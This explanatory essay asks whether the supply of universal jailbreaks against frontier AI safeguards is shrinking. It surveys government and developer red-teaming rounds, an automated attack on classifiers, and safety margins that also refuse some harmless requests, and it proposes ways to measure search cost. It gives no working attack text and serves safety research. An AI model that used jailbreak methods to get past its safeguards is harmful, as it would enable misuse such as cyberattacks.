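The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the safeguards of most leading developers. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, but this was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to find one for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours.

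Progress was uneven. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. More capable models were barely more robust than weaker ones. Davies attributes the gains in robustness mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, such as separate classifiers.

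In February 2026, the institute announced a fully automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, believe it is the first such attack. It triggers so many warnings that developers could look for it by monitoring many interactions together.

Later that year, the institute tested OpenAI's defences against misuse for cyberattacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. For the next model, the institute reported jailbreaks in rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards in response. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and that they appeared to leave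 the model's abilities intact. By launch in July, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate each reported jailbreak, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

The testers had advantages that ordinary attackers lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and live feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. Even so, the result shows that failing to find a jailbreak depends heavily on who is searching. The AI Security Leaderboard found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in this release.

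OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. The best jailbreak initially let the model complete 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test despite the safeguards, and further changes cut this to 0%. KataGo similarly learned to beat every attacker it had trained against, but the Go experiments show that stopping known attacks is easier than stopping new ones.

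Anthropic says that the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Claude Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Three days after the launch in June 2026, the US government imposed export controls because Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of the safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for all users.

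According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the reported technique exposed only routine defensive work that several weaker models could also do. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and restored access on 1 July. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

Fable 5's safeguards include a *safety margin*, in which the classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers may then reach only material in this margin, not the dangerous material. This resembles moving a decision boundary away from dangerous inputs instead of patching one failure at a time. It can protect against attacks nobody has found yet, but it also causes the model to refuse some legitimate requests.

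OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reports that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement on jailbreaks OpenAI can already test for, but the refusal rate doesn't measure how long it would take to find new ones.

### An endless supply or a shrinking one

Testers keep finding new jailbreaks after every repair, which suggests that the supply is inexhaustible. But in some areas each new jailbreak takes longer to find, which suggests that the supply is shrinking.

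Neither inference is safe. Suppose a model has 100 universal jailbreaks, all equally easy to find and each needing its own patch. As with the typos in the lookup table, the search slows as fewer remain. If testers take an hour on average to find the first, they take two hours to find the next one once half are gone, and 100 hours to find the last. Testers who search long enough succeed in every round until no jailbreaks are left, so their success doesn't show that the number of jailbreaks is unlimited.

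In this example, a 40-fold rise in search time would mean that developers had removed 97.5% of the jailbreaks. But suppose the first model had one well-known jailbreak that took ten minutes to look up and apply, and countless others that each took seven hours to find. Removing the well-known one would raise the search time about 40-fold, and the next hundred patches would not raise it further. The institute's comparison partly fits this second case, because the ten-minute attack was already public and the institute's experts had to develop the seven-hour one themselves.

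A longer series of measurements could distinguish these cases. Testers would attack a model, wait for the patch and attack again, recording how long each search takes, including those that fail. If the time per jailbreak stays flat over many patches, many more of similar difficulty remain. If it rises faster and faster, the testers are running out of jailbreaks they can find. OpenAI's rounds with the UK institute come closest to such a series, and success within hours in round after round looks more like the flat case. But the system card gives no times for individual rounds, and the testers may have been learning about the system as they went.

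Tseng and colleagues compared attacks on KataGo, a Go program, before and after patching. After nine rounds of patching, a newly trained attacker needed the equivalent of 500 days on one GPU to pass a 60% win rate against KataGo searching with 256 visits per move. The original attacker had taken longer to learn to beat the unpatched version. At 4,096 visits, however, the new attacker stalled at a 4% win rate, whereas the original had quickly gone on to win at higher visits. The patches therefore made KataGo much harder for a new attacker to beat when KataGo searched a lot, but no harder when it searched little.

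### What a fair measure of search cost needs

The effort needed to find an attack measures progress only if other things, including the attackers' skill, stay the same. Davies says that whenever defenders have made progress, the institute's team has developed more sophisticated attacks, and that developers are still "a long way from cracking it". Hours of expert time may therefore understate how much the defences have improved. Automation also makes these hours harder to compare, because an attack that once took an expert days might later take only computing time. An estimate of cost in money, such as those in the AI Security Leaderboard, can include both expert time and computing time.

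Refusals of harmless requests also have to stay constant, because a developer can always make jailbreaks harder to find by blocking more of everything.

The quality of the answers matters too, because a jailbreak may get past the filters but leave the model less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, one jailbreak lowered its score from 74% to 32% and another lowered it to 49%. If the jailbreaks that remain after patching degrade the model's answers more and more, patching reduces the danger even if the number of jailbreaks never falls.

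Two other measurements would give more direct evidence of how many jailbreaks are available to attackers. Separate teams could attack the same frozen version of a model and use the overlap between their lists to estimate the total, a method called capture–recapture. A developer could also hold back half of the reported jailbreaks, patch the model using the other half and test how many of the held-back ones still work. If most of them stop working, each patch is removing far more than the jailbreak that prompted it.

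Companies already have much of the data for these comparisons, but outsiders see little of it. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI and Anthropic require confidentiality agreements in their bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction, and Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. The public record is therefore a poor guide to how many jailbreaks there are.

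Anthropic and other companies drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. It scores how many kinds of task a jailbreak works on and how hard the technique is to obtain, from already public to requiring months of specialist work. If companies published these two scores for every confirmed jailbreak, outsiders could see whether the broad ones were becoming harder to find. The overall severity level would be less useful for this because it also depends on what other tools can do, so a jailbreak can drop to a lower level just because rival models have improved.

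For now, the two readings fit different areas. In biological misuse, experts now take much longer to find jailbreaks, and the institute suggests that subjects with fewer legitimate uses may be easier to defend. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders ask for much the same help, so wider filters quickly start to block legitimate work. The institute succeeded in every round on GPT-5.6, which suggests that cybersecurity jailbreaks were still plentiful in mid-2026. But no universal jailbreak was found for Fable 5 before its launch, which shows that a developer can make the search much harder if it is willing to refuse more harmless requests.
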